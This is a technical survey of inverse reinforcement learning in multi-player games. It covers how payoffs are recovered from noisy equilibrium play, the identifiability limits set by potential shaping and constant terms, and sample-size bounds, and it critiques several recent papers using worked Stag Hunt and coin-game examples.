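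In the regularised version, each player also gets an entropy bonus at every step, weighted by τ. Let V_h(s) be the value to player 1 of being in state s at step h, counting all later rewards and entropy terms. The Q-function, Q_h(s,a,b), is the value of taking a particular pair of actions there. The two are linked by the Bellman equations:

Q_h(s,a,b) = r_h(s,a,b) + γ E[V_{h+1}(s′)]

V_h(s) = μ_hᵀQ_hν_h + τH(μ_h) − τH(ν_h).

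In the second equation, μ_h and ν_h are the players' strategies in state s, and Q_h is the m-by-n matrix for that state. The discount factor γ is at most 1. Nothing follows the last step, so V_{H+1} is zero.

With these equations, we can solve the game as a series of one-shot games, starting from the last step. There, each state is a zero-sum game with exactly one quantal response equilibrium. Solving these games gives V_H, which gives Q_{H−1}, and so on back to the first step. In every state the players follow the logit formulas, with Q_h in place of the payoff matrix.

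Suppose two players play the coin game twice at τ = 1, with no discounting. If both show heads in the first round, the second is a bonus round, in which player 1 gets 1 more than usual whatever happens. In the second round, the players show heads with probabilities 0.489 and 0.391, with or without the bonus.

An ordinary second round is worth 0.22 to player 1. Of this, 0.20 is expected payoff, and 0.02 comes from player 1 mixing more evenly than player 2. A bonus round is worth 1.22. Adding these values to the first-round payoffs gives

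Q₁ = [[3.22, −0.78], [−0.78, 1.22]].

The players therefore treat the first round as if two heads paid 3 instead of 2, and show heads with probabilities 0.466 and 0.311.

Entropy can also make a state that offers no reward attractive. If all payoffs in a state are zero, and player 1 has four actions there while player 2 has two, the state is worth τ(log 4 − log 2), or about 0.69τ, to player 1. An observer who left entropy out of the future value would mistake this attraction for a reward.

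### From play back to rewards

Liao and colleagues reverse this calculation. They assume that the observer knows τ, γ and a list of d features φ(s,a,b), which may now depend on the state. Rewards are weighted sums of these features, and so are the transition probabilities:

r_h(s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)·ω_h and P_h(s′|s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)·π_h(s′).

The weights ω_h and π_h(s′) are unknown. The expected future value is also a weighted sum of the features, because it averages the next states' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. The Q-function is therefore φ(s,a,b)·θ_h for some weights θ_h.

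The observer starts by counting how often each player chose each action in each state at each step. These frequencies give m + n − 2 equations per state, as in a one-shot game, but all the states at a given step share the same θ_h. With four states and five actions per player, there are 32 equations at each step for the d weights in θ_h. The observer solves them by least squares or, if the solution isn't unique, keeps every θ_h that nearly satisfies them.

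The observer then puts the estimated Q-function and strategies into the second Bellman equation to get an estimate V̂_h(s) for every state.

To find the expected future value, the observer doesn't need the full table of transition probabilities. In each of the T recorded episodes, the players were in some state at step h, took some pair of actions, and ended up in a state whose value the observer has already estimated. Liao and colleagues fit these values to the features by ridge regression, choosing the weights w_h that minimise

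Σ (φ(s,a,b)·w_h − V̂_{h+1}(s′))² + λ‖w_h‖²,

where the sum runs over the episodes. The penalty λ keeps the weights from becoming very large when the record contains little information about some of them. A larger λ makes the estimate more stable but pulls it towards zero. They suggest choosing λ by cross-validation or using a small constant such as 0.001.

Subtracting the future value from the Q-function leaves the reward:

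r̂_h(s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)·(θ̂_h − γŵ_h).

In the two-round example, suppose the observer knows the payoffs in both kinds of second round. The observer then values the second round at 0.22 without the bonus and 1.22 with it, and learns from the transitions that only two heads lead to the bonus. Subtracting 1.22 from 3.22 correctly gives a reward of 2 for two heads.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step because it needs V̂_{h+1} before it can find r̂_h. But errors don't build up, since the observer estimates each Q-function directly from play at that step. A poor estimate of the Q-function at step 6 affects only the rewards for steps 5 and 6. Liao and colleagues say that r_h is unique only if the rank condition holds at step h and every later step. This is stricter than necessary. The formula for r_h uses only Q_h and V_{h+1}, so the condition needs to hold only at steps h and h +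 1.

### Rewards now or rewards later

In the two-round game, the observer had to be told about the bonus. Play in the second round is the same with or without it, so the observer could not infer it from the record. The players would also behave the same way in both rounds if there were no bonus and two heads in the first round paid 3 immediately.

This is an example of potential shaping. Take any function g_h(s) of the state and the step, with g_{H+1} = 0, and replace the rewards by

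r_h(s,a,b) + g_h(s) − γ E[g_{h+1}(s′)].

Working backwards again shows why play doesn't change. If the value of each state at step h + 1 has risen by g_{h+1}, the expected future value rises by γE[g_{h+1}(s′)], which cancels the last term. Every entry of Q_h in state s therefore rises by the same amount, g_h(s), so no player's comparison between actions changes. V_h(s) also rises by g_h(s), so the same argument applies to the step before. In the example, setting g₂ to −1 in the bonus round and 0 elsewhere removes the bonus and adds 1 to the immediate reward for two heads.

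Cao and colleagues found the same free function for single agents. Freihaut and Ramponi also found it in games, both under entropy regularisation and when the players follow an exact Nash equilibrium without randomising.

Mistaking a later reward for an immediate one is harmless until the transitions change. Suppose the bonus round now follows two tails instead of two heads. In the true game, two heads and two tails are then both worth 2 plus the value of an ordinary round, so both players show heads half the time. An observer who believed that two heads gave a reward of 3 immediately would predict no change, and would expect player 2 to keep showing heads 31% of the time when the true figure is 50%.

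Without features, potential shaping adds to the ambiguity already present in one-shot games. A game with four states, six steps and five actions per player has 600 rewards, and play provides 192 equations, which leaves 408 dimensions undetermined. Of these, 384 are in the interaction part of the Q-function, 16 for each state and step. The other 24 are the values of g, one for each state and step.

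Features can remove this ambiguity, but only by assumption. If some weighted sum of the features depends on the state alone, it has the same value for every action, so it drops out of all the equations and the rank condition fails. If no such sum exists, the assumed Q-function cannot include g. In the two-round game, an observer whose features describe only the coins gets the same Q-function for both kinds of second round and concludes that two heads paid 3 in the first round. This answer is unique given the features, but it is wrong because the features omit whether the round was a bonus round.

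### A constant that the features can't remove

Under the linear-transition assumption, one such sum always exists, so the rank condition can never hold exactly. Liao and colleagues state that the rewards are unique if and only if the matrix of coefficients at each relevant step has rank d. But whatever the players do, the game must move to some state, so the transition probabilities add up to 1:

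Σ P_h(s′|s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)·Σ π_h(s′) = 1,

where both sums run over the next states s′. Write v for the vector Σ π_h(s′). Then φ(s,a,b)·v = 1 for every state and every pair of actions.

As in one-shot games, if a weighted sum of the features is constant, it drops out of every equation, so the rank is at most d − 1. More data can't raise this limit, because it follows from the model's assumptions.

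For example, suppose the features record whether both coins show heads, both show tails, or they differ. In every outcome, exactly one of these is true, so v = (1, 1, 1).

The rank is therefore at most d − 1. When it reaches d − 1, the observer knows Q_h and V_h up to the same constant c_h at each step. The reward r_h is then known up to c_h − γc_{h+1}, which can be any number, so the rewards are identifiable at best up to one constant per step. Requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as Liao and colleagues do, narrows the range of these constants but generally doesn't fix them.

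The constants don't affect play, because every episode has the same number of steps and players receive the constants whatever they do. Requiring rank d − 1 and setting one reference reward to zero at each step is therefore enough to repair the result. The constants would matter if the rewards were reused in a game that could end early, because positive constants would encourage players to prolong the game and negative ones would encourage them to end it.

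### How much play the observer needs

An observer who counts actions separately in each state needs to see every state often enough. Liao and colleagues assume that, at every step, the game is in each state with probability at least C. This rules out games that always start from the same position, since every other state then has probability zero at the first step. The observer could leave out the states that the game can't reach at a given step, but some reachable states may still be very rare. Noisy players eventually reach every state that some sequence of actions can lead to, but a state that requires three moves with a probability of 1% each is reached only about once in a million episodes.

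Under this assumption, Liao and colleagues prove that the distance between the estimated and true feasible sets shrinks like 1/√T. They measure it by the largest error in any single reward. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is of order

(S(m + n) + √(Sd))/√T.

Doubling the number of states, S, can require more than four times as many episodes. The factor of four leaves out the constant in front, which grows as C shrinks, and C can't be more than 1/S.

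The bound applies only when the number of episodes, T, is large. With four states, six steps and five actions per player, it takes about 69,000 episodes for the bound to hold with 95% probability, even if all states and all actions are equally likely. If the rarest action has a probability of 5% instead of 20%, it takes about 1.1 million. These are worst-case requirements, and the method may well work with fewer episodes.

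Freihaut and Ramponi avoid the problem of rare states by assuming that the observer can sample any state and pair of actions at will, as in a simulator. Rare actions still raise their bound on the number of samples, which grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16. The bound also grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the players.

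In January 2026, Liao and colleagues released an extended version of their paper, which includes a method that doesn't need to see every state often. It assumes that player 1's strategy has the form

μ_h(a|s) = exp(ϑ_h·ψ(s,a)) / Σ exp(ϑ_h·ψ(s,a′)),

where ψ is a second list of known features and ϑ_h is a list of unknown weights. Player 2's strategy has the same form with its own features and weights. The observer finds the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Since all the states share the same weights, play in common states helps the observer predict play in rare ones. When solving for the Q-function, the observer also weights each state's equations by how often the state occurred.

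The error still shrinks like 1/√T, but it is now averaged over states, so large errors in rare states have little effect. The bound now depends on the number of states, S, only through √(Sd). With four times as many states, reaching the same error bound takes at most four times as many episodes, compared with 16 times for the counting method.

The difficulty is finding suitable features ψ. In equilibrium, player 1's log-ratios are

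log(μ_h(a|s)/μ_h(1|s)) = (1/τ) Σ ν_h(b|s) [φ(s,a,b) − φ(s,1,b)]·θ_h,

where the sum runs over player 2's actions. The weights θ_h multiply averages of the known features φ, but these averages depend on player 2's strategy, which changes from state to state. The observer doesn't know that strategy in advance, so knowing φ doesn't generally provide a suitable ψ. If the observer picks a poor ψ, the estimated strategies will be wrong even with unlimited data.

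### The simulated game with six steps

Liao and colleagues tested their approach on a game with four states, six steps, five actions per player and τ = 2. The rewards depended on two features with weights 0.8 and −0.6 at every step. They repeated the simulation 100 times at each sample size and averaged the errors:

| Samples | Error in rewards | Error in predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
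| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, an error that shrinks like 1/√N should fall by a factor of about 3.2. The error in predicted play fell by a similar factor, 2.9, but the error in the rewards fell by a factor of only 1.7. At the 1/√N rate, the reward error would have reached about 0.78 instead of 1.44. The logarithmic factors in the theorem would raise this only to about 0.89.

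In a conference presentation, Liao and colleagues said that the empirical convergence matches the theory. This is true of the predicted play, but the reward errors appear to be levelling off. Suppose the squared error is the sum of the squares of a fixed part and a part that shrinks like 1/√N. A fixed part of about 1.28 then matches the first and last rows of the table and gives 1.96 and 1.59 for the middle rows, close to the reported 1.90 and 1.56.

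The constant at each step could explain the fixed part, though this is an interpretation that Liao and colleagues don't discuss. Their program returns one set of weights from the confidence set, and the data don't determine how far those weights lie along v. If the reported error covers all 100 rewards at a given step, shifting every reward by 0.13 would be enough to produce it. Such a shift wouldn't affect play, which fits the steady improvement in the other column. Other directions may also be hard to estimate, so the constant may not be the whole explanation.

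The slow fall in the reward error is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that every estimated reward function is close to *some* feasible one. The table shows the distance to the true one, and the two distances are the same only when the true reward function is the only feasible one.

The simulation may also be too easy to test whether the method can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Liao and colleagues describe its two features as functions of the players' actions alone. If so, the rewards don't depend on which of the four states the players are in, so the players have no reason to prefer one state to another, and each step is in effect a one-shot game.

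### Many steps with an unknown noise level

Virk and colleagues extend their method for an unknown τ to Markov games that go on indefinitely, with γ below 1. As in the one-shot case, they need to know the length of θ, which here contains the weights of the Q-function. They point out that potential shaping adds a term to the rewards while an unknown temperature multiplies them. They treat these as separate problems, although the observer of a Markov game faces both.

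They avoid potential shaping by assuming that the Q-function is a weighted sum of known features, without assuming the same of the transitions. The features then don't have to contain a constant to make transition probabilities add up to 1, so the rank condition can hold exactly. But the observer has to know which features make up the Q-function, which is a strong requirement. Someone who studies shops may know what affects a day's profit, but the Q-function also depends on future stock, the rival's strategy and both players' noise. Although Liao and colleagues can derive a linear Q-function from their assumption about transitions, the same assumption makes their rank condition fail.

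Virk and colleagues simulated a game with eight states, five actions per player, six features, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1.5. They built a Q-function from random features and weights, drew random transition probabilities, and computed the rewards that would produce that Q-function. With known transitions, the errors in both the weights and the rewards fell in proportion to the number of samples to the power −0.52, averaged over 50 trials. The exponent for the error in the temperature was −0.54. All three exponents are close to the −0.5 that their theorem predicts.

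The theorem covers only known transitions, so in another version of the simulation the observer estimated them by counting how often each state followed each combination of state and actions. The reward errors were almost the same with estimated transitions as with known ones, falling with powers of −0.48 and −0.50 respectively. Unlike in the six-step simulation, the reward error showed no sign of levelling off, as expected when the features contain no constant.

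Mistakes about which state comes next have little effect on the estimated rewards in this set-up, because the states have similar values. The entries of the Q-function are typically about 1 in size, but the value of a state is roughly an average over 25 pairs of actions, so the states' values typically differ by only about 0.2. Such mistakes would matter more if some states were much better than others, as when one shop runs out of stock.

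Virk and colleagues also drew the same number of samples in every state instead of following the game as it unfolded. A real record of two competing shops might include only a few stock-outs, and the observer would then have little evidence about how the shops behave in that state or what follows it.

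## Games that are not zero-sum

Two rival shops can both lose money in a price war, so one shop's loss isn't always the other's gain. In a game like this, each player has a separate payoff matrix, R₁ for player 1 and R₂ for player 2. Each player still trades off payoff against entropy, so the logit formula still holds with that player's own payoffs. But the observer now has to infer twice as many unknown payoffs from the same number of equations.

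### Separate payoffs, separate equations

Player 1's m − 1 log-ratio equations are the same as in the zero-sum case, with R₁ in place of Q. They are the only constraints on the mn entries of R₁, because player 2's n − 1 equations contain only R₂. Fu and colleagues used this separation to split an N-player problem into N single-agent problems.

The coin game shows how much information the zero-sum assumption supplied. When a mismatch pays 0, the observer could use both players' equations to find that two heads pay 3 and two tails pay 2. Without the assumption, only player 1's equation constrains player 1's payoffs:

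0.391θ₁ − 0.609θ₂ = −0.045.

Payoffs of 3 and 2 satisfy this, but so do −3.2 and −2, so the observer can no longer tell whether player 1 wants to match.

Some of the remaining ambiguity in the rewards can never affect play. Player 1's choices stay the same if we add to R₁ any amount that depends only on player 2's action. In a zero-sum game, player 2 would lose that amount and react to it, but here R₂ doesn't change. For example, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If we subtract 3 from each player's payoff whenever the *other* player cooperates, defecting still earns 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so play is the same at every temperature. But mutual cooperation now gives each player 0 and mutual defection gives each 1, so the players are no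 longer better off if both cooperate. An observer of a price war therefore can't tell from the prices alone whether both shops would be better off if it ended.

Knowing the features helps, as before, but if each player has separate weights, each player's equations must satisfy the rank condition on their own. If each player has ten actions, an observer can find at most nine weights per player.

### Average rewards and their errors

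Freihaut and Ramponi work out what play reveals in a Markov game with separate rewards. For each state s and action a of player 1,

Σ ν(b|s) R₁(s,a,b) = τ log μ(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where the expectation covers both player 2's action and the next state. The left side is the reward for a, averaged over what player 2 does. As with single agents, V can be any function of the state, so even this average is not fully determined. In a one-shot game, the terms in V reduce to a single unknown constant.

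To find the reward for one particular pair of actions, the observer has to choose the rewards for player 2's other actions freely, subtract their contribution from the average, and divide by ν(b|s). If player 2 rarely chooses b, this division greatly magnifies any error. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the error is

|R₁ − R̂₁| ≤ 2/(ν(b|s) ν̂(b|s)) × (τ |log μ(a|s) − log μ̂(a|s)| + γD + R_max Σ |ν(b′|s) − ν̂(b′|s)|).

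Here D is the largest error in the expected next value caused by wrong transition probabilities, and R_max is the largest possible reward. The main theorem omits the factor of 2, but the proof in the appendix includes it. The bound guarantees that every reward function that fits the true play has a nearby one that fits the estimated play. It doesn't guarantee that the observer will pick a reward function close to the true one.

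In a one-shot game, the bound is very loose. Subtracting the two formulas directly shows that the errors are divided by ν̂(b) only once. For an action that player 2 chooses 11% of the time, this multiplies them by about 9, while the bound multiplies them by about 165. In a game with many steps, the bound also omits a term, because a wrong estimate of player 2's strategy changes the predicted next state even when the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly. The missing term doesn't change how the required number of samples grows, since the sample bound already allows for errors of that size.

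That number is of order

γ² R_max² S m n / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴),

ignoring logarithms, where Δ is the smallest action probability. The target ε is the most a player could gain by deviating, under the true rewards and with entropy included, if everyone used strategies learned from the recovered rewards. The factor mn is the number of joint actions, each of which the observer samples in a simulator to learn where it leads. It grows exponentially with the number of players: ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and twenty have more than a million. The formula doesn't apply to one-shot games. It would require no data at γ = 0, although the observer would still have to estimate the strategies.

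### A noisy Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, observing two hunters who always chose Stag left most payoffs undetermined. Freihaut and Ramponi repeated the exercise with noisy hunters in a February 2025 version of their paper. Freihaut and Ramponi assume both hunters face the same payoffs. Each hunter gets A if both choose Stag and D if both choose Hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets B and the stag hunter gets C. The true values are A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0.

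The hunters have precisions of 0.5 and 1, so their temperatures are 2 and 1. In equilibrium they choose Stag with probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.89. An observer who knows the temperatures gets one equation from each hunter:

0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = 2.58

and

0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = 2.14.

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives A − B ≈ 3, and then D − C ≈ 1, both of which are correct. (The paper prints B − A = 3, which contradicts its own equations, and the published conference version omits the example.) The observer now knows that each hunter wants to do whatever the other does, which rules out both of the misleading games recovered from exact play.

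The two equations differ only because the hunters' temperatures differ. If the temperatures were equal, the hunters would choose Stag equally often and the second equation would repeat the first. Even with both equations, the observer can't compare A with D, and so can't tell whether the hunters would rather both hunt stag or both hunt hare.

The solution is also sensitive to sampling error. After 1,000 rounds, the standard error is about 0.4 for A − B but about 1.9 for D − C, because the hunters seldom choose Hare. In roughly 30% of records of this length, the estimate of D − C would be negative. The observer would then conclude that Stag is better whatever the other hunter does, the same mistake as in the first game recovered from exact play.

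The assumption that both hunters have the same payoffs matters even more. In the conference version, Freihaut and Ramponi report 10,000 simulated repetitions with a similar coordination game. The rewards recovered from noisy play created no new pure equilibria (ones in which nobody randomises), and they correlated better with the true rewards than those recovered from exact play. These results are encouraging, but they depend on which of the fitting rewards the program picks. Suppose player 1 gains 2.8 by choosing Stag over Hare when player 2 chooses Stag, and 1 when player 2 chooses Hare. Player 2 loses 1 by choosing Stag over Hare when player 1 chooses Stag, but gains 13.3 when player 1 chooses Hare. These payoffs satisfy both hunters' equations, yet the only pure equilibrium is now (Stag, Hare), although both hunters choose Stag in about 70% of rounds. To exclude games with this equilibrium,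 the observer would have to know that switching between Stag and Hare never changes player 2's payoff by more than about 9.7.

### Several noisy equilibria in one game

Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy regularisation because, according to their abstract, regularised Markov games "yield a unique equilibrium". Regularisation guarantees this in zero-sum games but not in games in general. They cite Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, whose uniqueness result covers a class of competitive games that excludes the Stag Hunt.

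Give both hunters the same temperature τ, and let s be the probability that each chooses Stag. Stag earns 3s on average and Hare earns 1 − s, so in equilibrium

log(s/(1 − s)) = (4s − 1)/τ.

At τ = 1 the only solution is s ≈ 0.94. At τ = 0.2 there are three solutions, at about 0.008, 0.17 and almost exactly 1. The middle one is unstable, because if one hunter chose Stag slightly more often, the other would respond by choosing it more often still. The other two are the noisy versions of (Hare, Hare) and (Stag, Stag). This game has three noisy equilibria whenever τ is below about 0.28.

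The equations hold at every equilibrium, even when a game has several. If the hunters are at the lowest equilibrium, we can correctly infer from their play how much better Hare is, on average, against an opponent who hardly ever chooses Stag. The highest equilibrium is less useful in practice because each hunter chooses Hare only about once in three million rounds.

Prediction is harder, even for an observer who knows all the payoffs and τ. Suppose τ = 0.2 and the observer learns that the payoff for a joint stag hunt will rise from 3 to 9. If the hunters are at the lowest equilibrium and stay near it, their probability of choosing Stag will rise only from 0.8% to 1.2%. If they manage to coordinate on the better outcome, it will rise to nearly 100%. The observer can't tell from the recovered rewards which will happen. The lowest equilibrium disappears only when the payoff exceeds about 10.1,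 which leaves a single prediction.

The inversion fails if the observer pools records from different equilibria. Suppose half of all pairs are at the lowest equilibrium and half at the highest, so that hunters choose Stag about 50% of the time overall. The equations then imply that Stag and Hare have the same expected payoff against an opponent who chooses Stag half the time, when Stag's is actually about 1 higher. One sign of the problem in the record is that the two hunters almost always make the same choice, while independent hunters with these frequencies would match only half the time.

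### When players' actions are correlated

In a correlated equilibrium, players may respond to a shared signal, for example by hunting stag on dry days and hare on wet ones, as long as nobody gains by ignoring it. Waugh and colleagues built their regret-based method, inverse correlated equilibrium, on this idea. The method needs known features, but it doesn't rely on the logit formula or the zero-sum assumption.

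To measure regret without knowing the weights, the observer calculates how much each possible switch, such as choosing Hare whenever a hunter would have chosen Stag, would change each feature on average. The maximum-entropy prediction is a joint distribution of actions, so it can include correlations like the hunters'. The calculation also yields weights, and therefore a reward function, but its main output is the prediction. Waugh and colleagues tested the method on simulated commuters choosing routes home and judged it by how well it predicted their choices. Liao and colleagues also contrast this focus on prediction with their own work, which aims to identify the payoffs.

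Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) also allow for correlation in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they use a different model of play, in which the players take turns revising their actions. Each player applies the logit formula to the other's current action instead of to the other's average behaviour. After many revisions, the joint distribution of their actions stabilises.

In the Stag Hunt at τ = 1, the hunters would both choose Stag 81% of the time and both choose Hare 11% of the time, with about 4% for each mismatch. When the other hunter chooses Stag, the log-ratio of Stag to Hare is log(0.81/0.04) ≈ 3. When the other chooses Hare, it is log(0.04/0.11) ≈ −1. These equal the true payoff differences, so under this model we can recover the interaction from a single record, which we cannot do with an ordinary noisy equilibrium.

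But if the hunters really choose independently, each will choose Stag just as often whatever the other does. An observer using this model would then conclude that neither hunter cares what the other does. So before choosing a method, the observer needs to know whether the players can respond to each other's current actions.

For games with many steps, Yu and colleagues train two neural networks for each player. One is a policy π that imitates the player. The other computes a score f, which a classifier uses to estimate the probability that an action came from the record and not from the imitator:

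exp(f)/(exp(f) + π).

The classifier learns to tell the two apart, while the imitator learns to choose actions with a high value of f − log π, which is a reward plus an entropy bonus with τ = 1. When the imitation is perfect, the classifier does no better than chance, so f must equal log π. The method then separates f into a reward and a potential-shaping term, and outputs a reward function and a policy for each player. In Yu and colleagues' tests on simulated cooperative and competitive games, the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. However, the imitators need a simulator to practise in.

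### Learning from changing conditions

Payoffs often depend on circumstances the observer can see, such as the season or the state of the economy. In *What Game Are We Playing?*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) use a neural network to turn such circumstances into a payoff matrix. A solver then computes the quantal response equilibrium, and the observer compares it with the recorded actions. To improve the network, the observer needs to know how the equilibrium changes with the payoffs.

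We can write the logit formulas for both players as p = F(p, θ), where p lists all the action probabilities and θ the payoffs. Differentiating both sides gives

dp/dθ = (I − ∂F/∂p)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse accounts for the players' reactions to each other. In the coin game at τ = 1, raising the prize for two heads by 0.1 would make player 1 show heads about 0.010 more often if player 2 didn't react. When player 2 does react, player 1 shows heads about 0.002 *less* often. An observer who ignored the reaction would adjust the payoffs in the wrong direction.

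Ling and colleagues assume a two-player zero-sum game, so there is always exactly one equilibrium. They tested the method on poker and security games. In the Stag Hunt at τ = 0.2, the result would depend on which equilibrium the solver returned. At about τ = 0.28, two of the equilibria merge and the derivative at both becomes infinite.

*Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) handles any number of players and continuous choices such as prices, but assumes exact Nash equilibrium. Each player's utility is a weighted sum of known functions, and the observer sees equilibria under many different conditions. Each observation limits the possible weights, and together these limits define a cone, since multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged. Cui and colleagues choose the incenter, the direction that makes the largest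 possible angle with the nearest boundary of the cone. Small changes in the data are least likely to rule out this direction. When players are only approximately in equilibrium, the cone may contain no usable weights, so the method looks for weights that violate the limits as little as possible.

One of their tests involves two firms that set prices x₁ and x₂. The demand for firm 1's product depends on both prices and on an economic indicator s, so its revenue is

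x₁(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃s + θ₄).

In equilibrium, a small change in x₁ must not increase revenue, so 2θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃s + θ₄ = 0. Each observation gives one such equation. But the equilibrium prices are themselves linear functions of s, so only two of the equations are independent as long as prices stay inside their allowed range. Two equations leave the four unknown weights free in one dimension besides their overall scale, however many observations there are. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the rule for choosing among the remaining weights.

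Cui and colleagues simulated 50 such games with 500 training observations each. After normalising the weights, their best method had an average error of 0.66, against 0.98 for the best alternative. With three firms that choose quantities, the errors were 0.56 and 1.09. These are clear improvements, but if normalising means scaling to length 1, an error of 0.66 still puts the estimated weights at an angle of about 39 degrees to the true ones. The best method also used prior knowledge about how the firms' incentives vary with prices or quantities. A simpler version without that knowledge did less well, but still beat the alternatives. Cui and colleagues also ran both versions on a simulated road network with 76 links, but compared them only with randomly chosen weights because the other methods were impractical there.

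### Rewards from recorded movement

Many records of behaviour come from animals or people, for whom no good simulator exists. In *MA-UITD* (multi-agent unilateral inverse temporal difference learning), Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer separate rewards for agents from a fixed record of their movements.

They assume that an agent's reward depends only on the state it arrives in, which includes the other agents' positions. A neural network shared by all the agents turns each state s into a list of features Φ(s), and agent i's reward is Φ(s)·wᵢ, where the weights wᵢ express that agent's preferences. A second network for each agent estimates Ψᵢ(s,a), the discounted total of the features that follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The long-term value of the action is Ψᵢ(s,a)·wᵢ, and the agent chooses among actions by applying the logit formula to these values.

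Training alternates between two goals. The recorded actions should have higher values than randomly chosen alternatives, and the totals should be consistent over time:

Ψᵢ(s,a) ≈ Φ(s′) + γΨᵢ(s′,a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action in the record. Since the other agents' recorded actions helped to produce s′, averaging over the record also averages over their behaviour. The method therefore needs no simulator and no model of the transitions. It does assume that each agent's expectations about the others match what they actually do. Citing Freihaut and Ramponi, Zhang and colleagues say that they seek a reward compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true one.

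One of the three simulated games, Gems, resembles a Stag Hunt. Each agent can collect a private gem worth 1, or the two can jointly collect a gem worth 6. The recorded play comes in equal parts from cooperative and competitive experts, who earn 3.58 on average. Agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method earned 2.95 and showed both kinds of behaviour. Those trained with Yu and colleagues' method always competed and earned 0.52.

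However, earning as much as the experts doesn't show that the recovered rewards are right. In a version of Gems with continuous movement, the trained agents earned 3.98 when the experts earned 3.34, so they can't have behaved in quite the same way. In the continuous games, correlations between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.34 to 0.83. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.29 to 0.40. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because many states have similar rewards, so small errors can reverse their order.

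They also applied the method to pairs of mice that received a reward only when both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The recovered rewards suggest that leaders valued particular places, while followers valued being close to their partner. The difference in how much they valued closeness was statistically significant (P = 0.026), but there were only five pairs.

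The followers may stay near the leader because it helps them reach the right zone at the right time, not because they value closeness for its own sake. Zhang and colleagues limited the reward to separate terms for each mouse's position and for the distance between them, so it had no term for both mice being in the same zone. A follower that wanted only the food or drink in that zone could therefore appear to value closeness.

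## Observing play against different opponents

In the coin game's equilibrium, player 2 shows heads 39% of the time, and we can't tell from that alone whether player 1 wants to match or mismatch. The two aims lead to different play against an opponent who shows heads at a different rate.

Suppose τ = 1 and player 1 knows that a new opponent shows heads 80% of the time. In the true game, player 1's reward for heads is 3 higher than for tails if the opponent shows heads, and 2 lower if the opponent shows tails. The average advantage of heads is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2, so player 1 shows heads with probability 0.88. In the game with no interaction part, which fitted the original play equally well, player 1 would still show heads with probability 0.49. In the game where player 1 wants to mismatch, the probability would be 0.11.

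The observer can also work backwards. Let D(H) and D(T) be player 1's advantage from heads when the opponent shows heads and tails. The old opponent and the new one each give an equation:

0.391 D(H) + 0.609 D(T) = −0.045

0.8 D(H) + 0.2 D(T) = 2.

The only solution is D(H) = 3 and D(T) = −2, which are the true differences. The observer didn't have to assume anything about features.

### How many opponents are enough

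For larger games, write D(a,b) = Q(a,b) − Q(1,b) for player 1's advantage from action a over the first action when the opponent chooses b. Suppose player 1 faces n different opponents. The k-th chooses b with probability νₖ(b), and player 1 responds with the strategy μₖ. The log-ratio formula then gives

Σ νₖ(b) D(a,b) = τ log(μₖ(a)/μₖ(1)), for k = 1, …, n,

where the sum runs over the opponent's n actions. For each a, these are n equations in n unknowns. If N is the matrix whose rows are the opponents' mixes, and ℓ(a) is the list of log-ratios for action a, the solution is

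D(a,·) = τN⁻¹ℓ(a).

N is invertible exactly when the n mixes are linearly independent. The same N is used for every a, so the number of opponents required depends on how many actions the opponents have, not on how many player 1 has.

The opponents don't need to be in equilibrium or even to care about the game, and the game doesn't need to be zero-sum. The only thing the observer can't learn from player 1 is an amount that depends on the opponent's action alone. In a zero-sum game, player 2's half of the original equilibrium supplies that too. With D(H) and D(T) known, player 2's equation in the coin game becomes

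0.489 × 5 + Q(T,H) − Q(T,T) = 0.443,

so Q(T,H) − Q(T,T) = −2, and the observer knows every payoff up to one constant.

With two actions, any two different mixes are linearly independent, so play against a third opponent tests the model. The log-ratio must change in proportion to the opponent's probability of heads. Against someone who shows heads 60% of the time, player 1's log-ratio should be 1, so player 1 should show heads 73% of the time. If the observed frequency differs, the logit formula is wrong or player 1 has misjudged the opponent.

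Opponents who play very differently from each other give more precise estimates. With 1,000 rounds against each of the two opponents above, the estimated interaction, whose true value is 5, has a standard error of about 0.28. If the second opponent showed heads 45% of the time instead of 80%, the standard error would be about 1.5. At τ = 1, the best pair is close to the simplest one, an opponent who always shows heads and another who always shows tails, with a standard error of about 0.18.

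At τ = 0.1 that pair would be useless, because player 1 would fail to match an opponent who always shows heads only once in about ten trillion rounds. But opponents who show heads 35% and 45% of the time keep player 1 close to indifferent, which reduces the standard error to about 0.17. So careful players aren't necessarily hard to learn from if the observer can find opponents who keep them close to indifferent.

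### The player has to respond

All of this assumes that player 1 knows or has learned the new opponent's mix and adjusts to it. Many artificial agents don't do this. An agent trained by playing against copies of itself and then frozen will show heads 49% of the time against everyone, including the opponent who shows heads 80% of the time.

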